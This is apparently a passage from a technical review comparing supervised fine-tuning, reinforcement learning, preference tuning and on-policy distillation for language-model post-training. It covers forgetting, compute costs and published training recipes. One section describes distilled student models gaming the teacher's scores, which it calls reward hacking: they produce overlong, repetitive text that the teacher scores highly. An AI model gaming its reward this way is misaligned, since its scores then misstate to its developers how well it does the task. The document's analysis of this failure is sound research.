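Every training example in the card game used the same rule, so a model could ignore the rule in the prompt and still fit the data perfectly. A training set with several rules would penalise that shortcut. RL training also used a single rule, but RL reinforces the model's own way of reaching an answer, which may already include reading the rule. The experiment therefore shows what each method does with narrow data, but leaves open whether SFT can teach a general rule from varied data.

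Several later studies try to improve SFT's generalisation by changing the data or the loss. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap with RL in models that process images. Chaudhry tested filtering by difficulty on text problems and found no such benefit, so the effect of filtering may depend on the task. Jiang and colleagues list DFT as an attempt to improve generalisation by changing the loss, and suggest that importance sampling and fresh samples could also help SFT.

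Karan and colleagues provide the strongest counterexample. SFT on expert mathematics solutions made a model worse at related problems, but SFT on versions rewritten for that model improved it about as much as RL did. In chemistry, a model trained on solutions rewritten once in its own words scored 61.3%, no better than with the original solutions, and only the full rewriting procedure did better. Another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, went from never solving some test problems, even in many attempts, to solving them as much as 67% of the time. Those problems were not among the training examples, so the model couldn't have solved them by copying.

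However, these were new problems of a familiar kind, whereas Chu and colleagues used rules that contradicted the training data. Poor tuning can't easily explain all of their results either. In the image version of the card game, SFT trailed RL even under the training rule, and ten extra runs that varied the learning rate and the trainable parts of the network didn't close the gap. Their results still support the claim that prolonged SFT on narrow data can make a model rigid and that RL on the same task can avoid this, but the broader claim that SFT only memorises does not hold up.

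### Forgetting and distance from the original model

A model can also get worse at old tasks when it learns a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

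A model trained by any method forgets less if it learns less, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs for each method. As RL improved performance on the new task, performance on the old ones barely changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only with much larger losses on the old ones, especially after mathematics training. In chemistry, SFT showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The RL runs had no explicit KL penalty, so such a penalty can't explain the difference.

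Their explanation is that most tasks have many correct solutions, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the original model because it can only reinforce responses that the model already writes. They call this preference for nearby solutions "RL's razor". Ordinary SFT moves the model towards whatever solution the examples use, even if that solution is unusual for the model. They also propose that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. This would be useful because nobody can test a language model on everything it used to know.

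To check this, the team built a small task with many correct answers. A network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a 4. The team first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothing, with 500 images for each. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. RL rewarded any answer with the right parity.

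Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original network gives each even digit a probability of 12% and each odd digit 8%. The nearest policy that is always correct gives each even digit 20%, and its KL divergence from the original is $\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.51. A policy that always answers 0 is equally accurate, but its divergence is $\log(1/0.12)$, or 2.12. Both policies earn the same reward, but only the second matches the SFT labels.

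Across roughly 500 runs for each method, a curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method produced the model. The size of the change in the network's weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used, and changes in its internal activations explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%, which is still strong for a measurement that uses no old tasks.

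In the most informative run, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct distribution closest to the original network's and used SFT to train a model on labels drawn from it. This model forgot less than one trained with RL. In another test, SFT on responses from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. In these tests, at least, the solution a model learned mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

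They also prove that a policy gradient with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest correct policy, but only for a class of policies that neural networks don't generally belong to. The proof treats each update as keeping the current model's correct responses and fitting the model to them. That also describes repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning with fresh samples, so the theorem doesn't show an advantage for RL over that method. The theorem also puts the trained policy first in the KL divergence, while the best predictor of forgetting puts the original model first. This hardly mattered in the digit experiment, where the theorem's order still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

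### Which part of RL protects old skills

A 2025 study by Lai and colleagues suggested that RL forgets less because it learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions with four methods. GRPO and SimPO both used wrong answers, but GRPO sampled from the current model while SimPO used responses from other models. The other two methods used only correct answers. One was ordinary SFT, and the other sampled from the current model and trained on its correct answers. This last method behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. Forgetting therefore depended much more on where the responses came from than on whether they included wrong answers.

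In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown number puzzle, then tested it on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two sets of safety prompts. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the SFT examples. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

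| Model and method | Countdown: gain / loss | IFEval: gain / loss | MMLU: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.5 / 36.4 | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain policy gradient | 7.5 / −0.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 10.4 / 29.2 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, plain policy gradient | 11.9 / −0.1 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 |
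| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. The plain policy gradient, which used no advantage estimates, often learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data protect old skills, while the way an algorithm calculates advantages mostly affects how much it learns.

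The result is surprising if one considers only the order of the KL divergence in each objective. SFT's objective spreads probability over everything in the target distribution, so it might be expected to preserve old skills better than RL's more selective objective. Chen and colleagues explored this in a simulation that used bell curves to represent old and new knowledge. When the policy was a single curve, SFT's objective did lose slightly less of the old knowledge (an overlap of 0.64, against 0.70 for RL). When the policy had separate curves for old and new knowledge, RL's objective moved the new curve and left the old one almost intact, while SFT's objective reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12. The second case is probably closer to practice because a real language model has many kinds of behaviour, but the simulation offers only an intuition.

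Their result for rejection-sampling fine-tuning is difficult to reconcile with the razor. This method, which trained the model on correct answers sampled once from the initial model, caused much more forgetting than RL at similar gains. In theory it should cause very little, because such answers come from the correct distribution closest to the initial model. Repeated training on a limited set of samples may have pushed the model well beyond the distribution that produced them. The link between KL divergence and forgetting is a useful regularity but not yet a law, since Chen and colleagues also report that it doesn't always hold in their experiments.

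A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, reduced the forgetting from this kind of SFT. But the model then scored lower on the new task, even with ten passes over the data instead of two.

### Separating the samples from the learning rate

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) used distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities, to separate some of the differences between SFT and RL. Either the student or the teacher generated the training responses, and the teacher scored every token in both cases. They independently varied the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence in the loss.

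The main experiments used 8-billion-parameter teachers to train 1-billion-parameter Llama students on medical, scientific and Countdown problems. The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the responses and 73% when the teacher did. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every condition with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. In a finer comparison on Countdown, reverse KL did better at the lower learning rate when the student wrote the responses.

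Forgetting depended almost entirely on the learning rate. At the lower rate, $10^{-5}$, average performance on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of which model wrote the training responses. In a sweep over a six-fold range of learning rates on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's responses forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison. With forward KL, the lower rate prevented most of the forgetting without changing accuracy on the trained task.

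On-policy samples did help with harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues trained students on Countdown puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four. Students trained on their own responses scored 10% to 15% higher, with either direction of the KL divergence. During 300 further steps of RL on four-number puzzles, some students trained on the teacher's responses rose from near zero to the highest scores, while some on-policy students improved quickly and then collapsed. The early advantage of on-policy training therefore did not reliably predict performance after RL.

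These results undermine the idea that training on a model's own samples always protects its old skills, but they don't necessarily contradict the razor. In distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities, so it moves towards much the same distribution wherever the text comes from. With a correctness reward, many solutions are acceptable, so on-policy training can settle on one close to the original model. This would also explain why students in the distillation study forgot a lot at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, while Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting in RL runs at rates up to that value. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

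The learning rate doesn't easily explain the earlier results either. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT at five learning rates, starting from $10^{-5}$, and still found a worse trade-off than with RL. Their SFT examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, whereas the distillation study used teachers from the student's own model family and graded every possible next token. Such a teacher gives more information per response and may change the student's usual style less. The distillation study also used students of at most 1.5 billion parameters and mostly short responses. In a test with longer mathematics solutions, on-policy training with reverse KL did best at the lower learning rate, but each condition was run only once.

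### Keeping old skills without RL

If RL reduces forgetting because it trains on fresh samples that a verifier accepts, SFT on such samples should reduce it too. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on instruction following and general knowledge. At the start of each pass through the data, the current model wrote new answers, and SFT then trained it on the correct ones. This version matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the trained task, with little or no forgetting. RL still caused the least forgetting, but refreshing the samples once per pass gave most of the benefit and took less computation than sampling at every step.

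Training on expert solutions can also cause less forgetting if the solutions are first rewritten to resemble the model's own writing. Karan and colleagues measured average accuracy on five benchmarks of older tasks. After chemistry training, it fell from 59.7% to 52.0% with ordinary SFT, but only to 58.6% with SFT on rewritten solutions. After medical training, it was 35.3% with ordinary SFT and 51.6% with rewriting, which prevented much of the loss but not all of it. On MMLU, however, the medical model trained on rewritten answers scored 52.3%, below the 61.4% from ordinary SFT. In mathematics, SFT on rewritten solutions and GRPO both kept the average on older tasks within a point of the base model.

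Models therefore forget less when they are trained towards solutions close to their own behaviour. RL does this by default when the reward accepts many answers, but repeated filtering and carefully rewritten data can do it too. Models trained with on-policy distillation, without any reward, also performed better on harder variants, so that benefit isn't unique to RL either.

GRPO's clearest advantage in these experiments was that it learned a lot while forgetting little. On Countdown, it improved the Llama 8B model by 60.4 points, compared with 7.5 for the plain policy gradient, and both models kept their old skills. Both methods sampled from the current model, so the advantage comes from the algorithm. The cause of the changed-rule results is less clear. Chu and colleagues compared PPO with SFT on fixed examples and didn't include repeated filtering, so their experiment can't separate the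 effect of RL from that of training on the model's own answers.

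## Distillation from a stronger model as an alternative

A developer with access to a stronger model can use it as a teacher instead of training with rewards. In plain distillation, the teacher writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the developer trains the weaker model, called the student, on that text with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared plain distillation with direct RL on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. One run used RL for more than 10,000 steps, and the other used SFT on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning data from R1's own training pipeline. The distilled model scored higher on AIME 2024 (72.6% against 47.0%), GPQA Diamond (62.1% against 55.0%) and MATH-500 (94.3% against 91.6%). Much smaller datasets can also work. *s1* (2025) used 1,000 curated examples and *LIMO* (2025) used 817 to get strong competition scores from instruction-tuned 32B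 models.

The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which took large-scale RL on a much bigger model. It shows that a developer with access to R1 gains more by distilling it into a small model than by running RL on the small model. DeepSeek concluded that progress beyond the best existing models may still need stronger base models and more RL.

### A score for every token

On-policy distillation keeps the teacher but trains on the student's own text, mistakes included. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from an AI company, describes the procedure:

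1. The student writes a response to a prompt, as in RL.
2. The teacher reads the response and calculates the probability it would have given to each token after the same preceding text. It doesn't have to write anything, so one pass through the network is enough.
3. Each token's advantage is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.
4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

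With $\pi$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the loss and the advantage are

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],\qquad A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to token $t$. This is the reverse KL, as in RL. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.18.

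A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per response, however long the response is, and only about 0.08 bits when the model succeeds once in 100 tries. A teacher model scores every token, and the scores can show where the reasoning went wrong. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The largest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the misguided lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets no penalty because it is predictable from the text before it.

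The teacher's scores carry more information than a verifier's single bit, but that information isn't always more useful. The scores measure how closely the student's text resembles what the teacher would have written, which depends partly on wording and style, while the verifier's bit indicates whether the answer is right.

### Supervised learning or RL?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An RL View of OPD*, show that the loss is an exact case of KL-penalised RL. Take the objective $J$ from earlier, set $\beta$ to 1, and let a response's reward be the log of how much more likely it is under the teacher than under the reference model. The reference model then cancels:

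$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T).$$

The best possible policy is the teacher itself, whereas ordinary RL has to search for its best policy.

The usual implementation is closer to supervised learning than this formula suggests, because it weights each token only by that token's own advantage. Suppose an early token incurs little penalty itself but leads the student into a passage where it disagrees with the teacher at every step. The full objective would also penalize the early token for those later disagreements, which the usual implementation ignores. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang et al., 2026) shows that this shortcut biases the update but makes it much less noisy. When responses double in length, the worst-case bound on the update's variance grows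 fourfold instead of sixteenfold.

On-policy distillation therefore shares RL's sampling and update rule, but it doesn't reward correct answers. Even so, in one experiment described below, a student scored 51% on competition mathematics after training with a teacher that scored 40%, and the experimenters couldn't explain why.

### The cost compared with RL

The strongest early claim came from the Qwen team's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models. Thinking Machines reproduces the figures:

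| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base. Plain distillation on 400,000 prompts brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company extrapolated that plain distillation would need about two million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation would use a ninth of the compute if the teacher's text already exists, and about a thirtieth if the developer has to generate it. But these savings depend on the extrapolation, and the company took its RL result from the Qwen report.

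Thinking Machines also claimed a 50- to 100-fold saving in compute over RL, which it inferred from a seven- to tenfold reduction in training steps. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* by counting arithmetic operations during training. Thinking Machines points out that such a count overstates how long the teacher's scoring takes in practice, because the scoring runs efficiently in parallel. But the count doesn't depend on hardware or code quality, and Liu and Li's team found no earlier study that had used it to show a saving over GRPO.

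By this count, GRPO takes ten operations per student parameter for each token the student generates, and distillation adds two per teacher parameter. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, distillation therefore takes nearly five times as much compute per token as GRPO, so it uses less compute overall only if the student learns from far fewer tokens.

Liu and colleagues compared distillation with GRPO, using the same starting model, prompts and number of samples per prompt. With released Qwen3 models as teachers, GRPO reached higher accuracy on mathematics and code for the same amount of computation. Changing the learning rate, batch size, student size or training software didn't change which method did better. They also isolated problems that the student never solved in 32 tries but the teacher solved more than 60% of the time. GRPO should have had almost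 nothing to learn from on these problems, but it still did better than distillation on new problems of the same kind.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of competition problems. Costs are in units of $10^{18}$ operations.

| Training | Samples per prompt | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 33.9% | 10.1 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-8B | 8 | 34.2% | 27.2 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-8B | 1 | 47.7% | not reported |
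| Distillation from the student's own GRPO version | 8 | 33.9% | 1.6 |
| Distillation from the student's own GRPO version | 1 | 33.9% | 0.2 |

The last row confirms a reduction of about 50 times, but only when the teacher is the student after GRPO. That GRPO run had already produced a model with the same score, so the total should include its 10.1 units, and distillation only adds to them.

The third row complicates the case against other teachers. Unlike GRPO, distillation scores each response separately. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that distillation did about equally well with one, four or eight samples per prompt. Comparing the methods at eight samples each therefore wastes compute on samples that distillation doesn't need. With one sample per prompt and eight times as many updates, distillation from Qwen3-8B beat GRPO's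 best score of 38.8%. Distillation had no such advantage on code or on a mixture of subjects.

The conflict with the Qwen figures remains. Liu and colleagues also tried a 4-billion-parameter student that plain distillation had already brought to 51.0%, close to the Qwen team's starting point. GRPO raised its score to 57.7%, while on-policy distillation from either of two 32B teachers lowered it to about 36%. On-policy distillation can bring large savings, but not yet reliably with an arbitrary teacher.

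### Growing length and collapse

When distillation failed in these experiments, the student usually kept generating text without ending its response. With the released Qwen3-4B as teacher, a student of the same size averaged more than 7,000 tokens per response by the ninth update, and soon every response reached the training limit. In the final test, 98% of its responses used nearly all of the 30,720 tokens allowed, and 64% contained repetition loops. The teacher's responses averaged under 13,000 tokens. When the teacher was instead a version of the student trained with GRPO, responses stayed about as long as those produced with GRPO.

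Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, explain the collapse as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task well. After they distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and 0% of the teacher's. The teacher rarely writes such text but scores it highly. Once text starts to loop, both models can easily predict the next repeated token, so the student receives little penalty for it, whereas ordinary reasoning is penalized wherever the two models' predictions differ.

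The reverse KL is low only when the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability, which is why Thinking Machines had called it "unhackable". But a teacher's next-token probabilities can be a poor guide to the quality of text that it would never have started. Before training, Cui and colleagues ranked the student's responses by the teacher's scores. Long, repetitive responses ranked highest in the run that later collapsed, while correct, shorter ones ranked highest in a successful run with a different pair of models. A developer could run the same check before committing to a teacher. Ignoring responses that hit the length limit raised average accuracy by 3.1 points, and a round of SFT beforehand also helped.

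Some distillation failures occur because the teacher and student split the same text into different tokens. Training can then penalise the student for how its text is tokenised. Fu and colleagues distilled OpenThinker3-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 28.2% to 36.4%. Ignoring the mismatched special tokens raised it to 40.7%. Comparing the models on the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, instead of only on the token the student generated, gave 41.7%. The teacher scored 56.0%, so slightly more than half of the original gap remained.

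### Sampling from the student only once

Fresh samples may do harm if the student's text deteriorates during training. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had the student write one response to each prompt before training, had the teacher score those responses once, and used them throughout. The student's probabilities, and therefore the advantages, still changed with every update.

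The paper compares distillation on fixed samples with ordinary on-policy distillation for 17 pairs of models, trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems. Over the whole course of training, fixed samples did better for 14 pairs, by more than one point for ten of them. The largest lead at the end of training was 13.1 points, for a 14B student with a 235B teacher. Training on fixed samples was up to 11.4 times faster because it required no sampling or further teacher computation. The paper's headline gain of 13.6 points is less reliable because it compares the method with another paper's result from a run with a longer response limit. With equal limits, the difference for the same pair of models was 9.5 points.

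The advantage of fixed samples depended on how well the student and teacher agreed at the start. Zhao and colleagues measured how many of the student's 64 likeliest tokens were also among the teacher's 64 likeliest. Fixed samples helped most when this overlap was about 60%. At higher overlaps the two methods performed similarly, and fresh samples sometimes did better. Fixed samples also required a student that was already competent. When the student was an untuned base model, its initial responses were too poor, and fresh sampling did better.

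Training on fixed text from the teacher worked less well than training on fixed text from the student, so a stable data set alone doesn't explain the benefit. Piskorz and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two sources, perhaps because their teachers and students were more alike. Li and colleagues also found that old samples remain useful. A version of their method that stores and reuses earlier responses matched ordinary on-policy distillation with the first quarter of its sampling batches.

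These results fit the DPO experiments on mathematics, where older samples also worked well. Distillation seems to require text that is similar to the student's own and that the teacher can still score reliably. Constantly resampling from the student keeps the text similar but can make the teacher's scores less reliable.

### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation doesn't require a larger model. The teacher is a copy of the student that is given extra information, such as a document or a worked solution, and the student learns to respond as if it had that information too.

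*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) uses the idea to teach a model facts from Wikipedia. Training on fixed text reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth as many training tokens as training on the student's fresh samples, but fresh samples gave a higher final score. The paper attributes the slower start with fresh samples partly to the teacher's signal, which is strong for the first few tokens of the student's response and then drops. The drop presumably occurs because, once a response has started without the fact, the informed copy soon has nothing left to correct. The paper proposes a hybrid that is faster than fresh sampling and more accurate than fixed text.

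Self-distillation can also change how a model reasons. In an initial experiment with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by LMSYS (2026), an open-source AI group, the student learned to reason more briefly from a teacher and maintained its performance, with no reward for solving the task.

The evidence on reasoning ability is weaker. In the comparison by Karan and colleagues, self-distillation made a model slightly worse at hard mathematics problems. A copy of the model that is given the solution may write as if the answer were obvious, which is little help to a student model that has to find the answer itself.

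### The teacher's debt to RL

The main objection to distillation as an alternative to RL is that the teacher has usually been trained with RL itself. R1 is the clearest example, and in tests by Liu and colleagues, the most reliable teacher was a version of the student trained with GRPO. OpenThinker3-7B also depended on RL indirectly. Its developers used only SFT, but the training text came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that the Qwen team had trained with RL.

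Distillation can pass on RL's limitations along with its gains. In their successful runs, Cui and colleagues used two teachers that other groups had trained with RL from the student's own starting model. One of them raised the student's accuracy on AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. But after extra sampling and a manual check of the solutions, the original model could solve every problem that either distilled student had solved. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern for RL itself. But they also found that plain distillation from a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve, which makes sense if the teacher can use methods that the student lacks.

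RL can also add to what a model learns from the teacher's scores. Wang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation improved a model quickly and then levelled off or declined, while RL improved it more slowly but for longer. Adding the two losses didn't prevent the later decline. Their method uses correctness to decide whether to reinforce a response, and uses the teacher only to decide which tokens of a successful response deserve the most credit. It raised Qwen3-4B's average on mathematics benchmarks from 46.3% to 59.0%, three points higher than distillation alone.

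Distillation is still useful because one compute-intensive RL run can produce a teacher for many student models. It can also reduce the compute that RL requires. Liu and colleagues trained separate GRPO specialists in mathematics and code, then distilled both into one model with about 5% of the compute used to train the specialists. The whole process matched the performance of GRPO trained on both sets of problems together, with 42% fewer operations.

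The objection is strongest for a developer whose model is already the best available, because there is no stronger teacher to copy. The developer can distil only from specialist models it has trained itself or from copies of its model that are given extra information.

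## What developers' training recipes show

Companies that release open models often publish technical reports on how they trained them. These reports cover larger models and more varied tasks than most of the experiments above, but they are observational evidence. A team that pays for RL in one release after another probably finds it worth the money. But the reports don't show that filtered fine-tuning or DPO would do worse with the same effort, because teams rarely train a second version that way for comparison and seldom describe failed attempts. Teams also copy one another, so several similar recipes may not reflect independent judgments.

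### Three generations of Llama

Meta has changed its mind about RL twice. For Llama 2, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained five successive versions of the chat model as they collected more human comparisons. The first four used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and the fifth added PPO. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling. The smaller models were fine-tuned on its best answers, which is a form of distillation.

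Meta stopped using PPO with Llama 3. In each of six rounds, the model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers per prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the team ran SFT and then DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that RL algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. Meta had tried PPO and found that DPO took less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. This is useful evidence against RL because a well-funded team tried both methods, but Meta published no scores for the comparison. Its DPO was also less offline than usual, since each round used new comparisons of responses from the best recent models.

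Meta returned to online RL with Llama 4 in April 2025, placing it between light rounds of SFT and DPO. Meta said that too much SFT and DPO could restrict the model's exploration during RL and reduce its accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. The team therefore removed more than half of the SFT data as too easy, and 95% for the largest model. During RL, it kept using the latest model to filter out easy prompts. Again, Meta published no comparison with the earlier recipe. By then, reasoning models had made checkable problems a much larger part of post-training, so the return to RL may reflect a change in tasks as much as a new view of the algorithms.

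### What each stage adds

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes scores for each stage of training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1 base models using SFT, then DPO, then PPO on mathematics problems and instructions for which a program could check the model's responses.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer model family that includes a reasoning version called Think. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, Ai2 used about 2.3 million reasoning examples for SFT, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for RL, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated the SFT examples. The RL stage used a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty.

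The table gives scores in per cent, with the larger Think model standing for Olmo 3.

| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, average of 12 evaluations | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B, average of 12 evaluations | 72.6 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
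| Olmo 3 Think 32B, AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |

For the smaller Tülu model, DPO raised the average score by 4.0 points and RL by only 0.4. RL raised scores by 1.3 to 3.3 points on the three individual tests in the table, which measure skills it trained directly, while most of the other scores hardly changed or fell slightly. In Olmo 3, RL added less than two points in competition mathematics and code, but it added 13 points on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, after DPO had lowered that score.

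These numbers are the most direct public evidence on what RL adds after preference tuning, but they depend on the order of the stages. The first method to run gets the easy gains, so RL might have added much more if it had come straight after SFT. The gain in the table is also small partly because the RL run ended while the model could still improve. Ai2 later continued the run for about three weeks and released the result as Olmo 3.1, which scored 78.1% on AIME 2025 and 68.1% on IFBench.

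The earlier OLMo 2 models went through the same three kinds of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that RL on checkable answers brought notable improvements at both model sizes it first covered. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that the 7B model improved little after RL on a skill that none of the stages targeted, recalling information from its prompt. The base model failed 194 of 400 times, and failures fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RL. In a separate Olmo run that applied RL for code directly to a base model, recall accuracy fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. The paper warns that comparing public checkpoints in this way doesn't isolate the effect of any one training objective.

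### How the 2026 recipes divide the work

DeepSeek's V3.2 recipe included a stage of RL on a mixture of domains. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" this stage in the successor model, but DeepSeek still used RL earlier in the recipe. It first trained more than ten specialist models, each with SFT and then GRPO in its own domain, and then used distillation to merge them into one. It also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort by changing the length penalty during RL.

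DeepSeek also extended RL to tasks without checkable answers. The model itself judges responses against written criteria, replacing a reward model that returns a single number. RL trains the model both to write responses and to judge them. This reduced the number of human annotations the company needed.

Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) describes RL training first for reasoning, then for agents, then for general conversation. Each stage can erode skills learned in earlier ones, so the team finished with on-policy distillation, using the final models from those earlier stages as teachers. RL also shaped the model before these stages, because the team used specialist RL models and rejection sampling to improve the SFT data for coding and agents. When a recorded attempt contained a mistake, the team left it in the text but excluded it from the loss, so that the model could learn to recover from the mistake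 without learning to make it.

For reasoning, the GLM-5 team chose problems that GLM-4.7, its previous model, rarely or never solved but stronger models could. A model learns little from such problems at first, whether through filtered fine-tuning or RL, although the team sampled 32 responses per problem and started from a better model than GLM-4.7.

The same report shows how easily RL can break. GLM-5 uses a routine to select which earlier tokens to attend to, and fast versions of it sometimes selected different tokens for the same input. As a result, the copy of the model that wrote responses did not always match the copy in training, and performance dropped drastically after a few RL steps. A slower but consistent routine fixed the problem.

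NVIDIA uses RL both before and after distillation in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The 30-billion-parameter model first goes through SFT, RL for instruction following and RL on a mixture of domains. After distillation, it goes through RL on human preferences, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering.

The mathematics teacher in this recipe was the original SFT model, because some of the RL training had shortened the model's reasoning and could hurt its mathematics. In a test on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0%, the teacher's level. The released model, after every later RL stage, scored 92.4%. SFT therefore seems to account for nearly all of the model's ability in competition mathematics. But the SFT data included more than four million solutions, mostly from DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant of it, so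 the gains still came indirectly from the RL used to train those models.

Yang and colleagues also report that distillation took fewer steps than RL. On the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of RL on preferences reached 80.7. But the teacher for those prompts had gone through RL on preferences, and the 52 steps don't include the teacher's training.

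Two other recipes use rejection sampling and SFT more heavily. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* uses rejection sampling to carry gains from one RL stage to the next. After the first stage, the model writes four solutions to each question. The team keeps those with a correct answer and sound reasoning, and favours questions on which the four attempts agree. It then trains a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these examples, because the RL model's responses had become less varied and some of its correct answers came from bad reasoning. The final RL stage trains two specialists from this copy, one for tasks with graded scores, such as pointing at an object, and one for tasks with right-or-wrong scores. The team then merges the two specialists' parameters.

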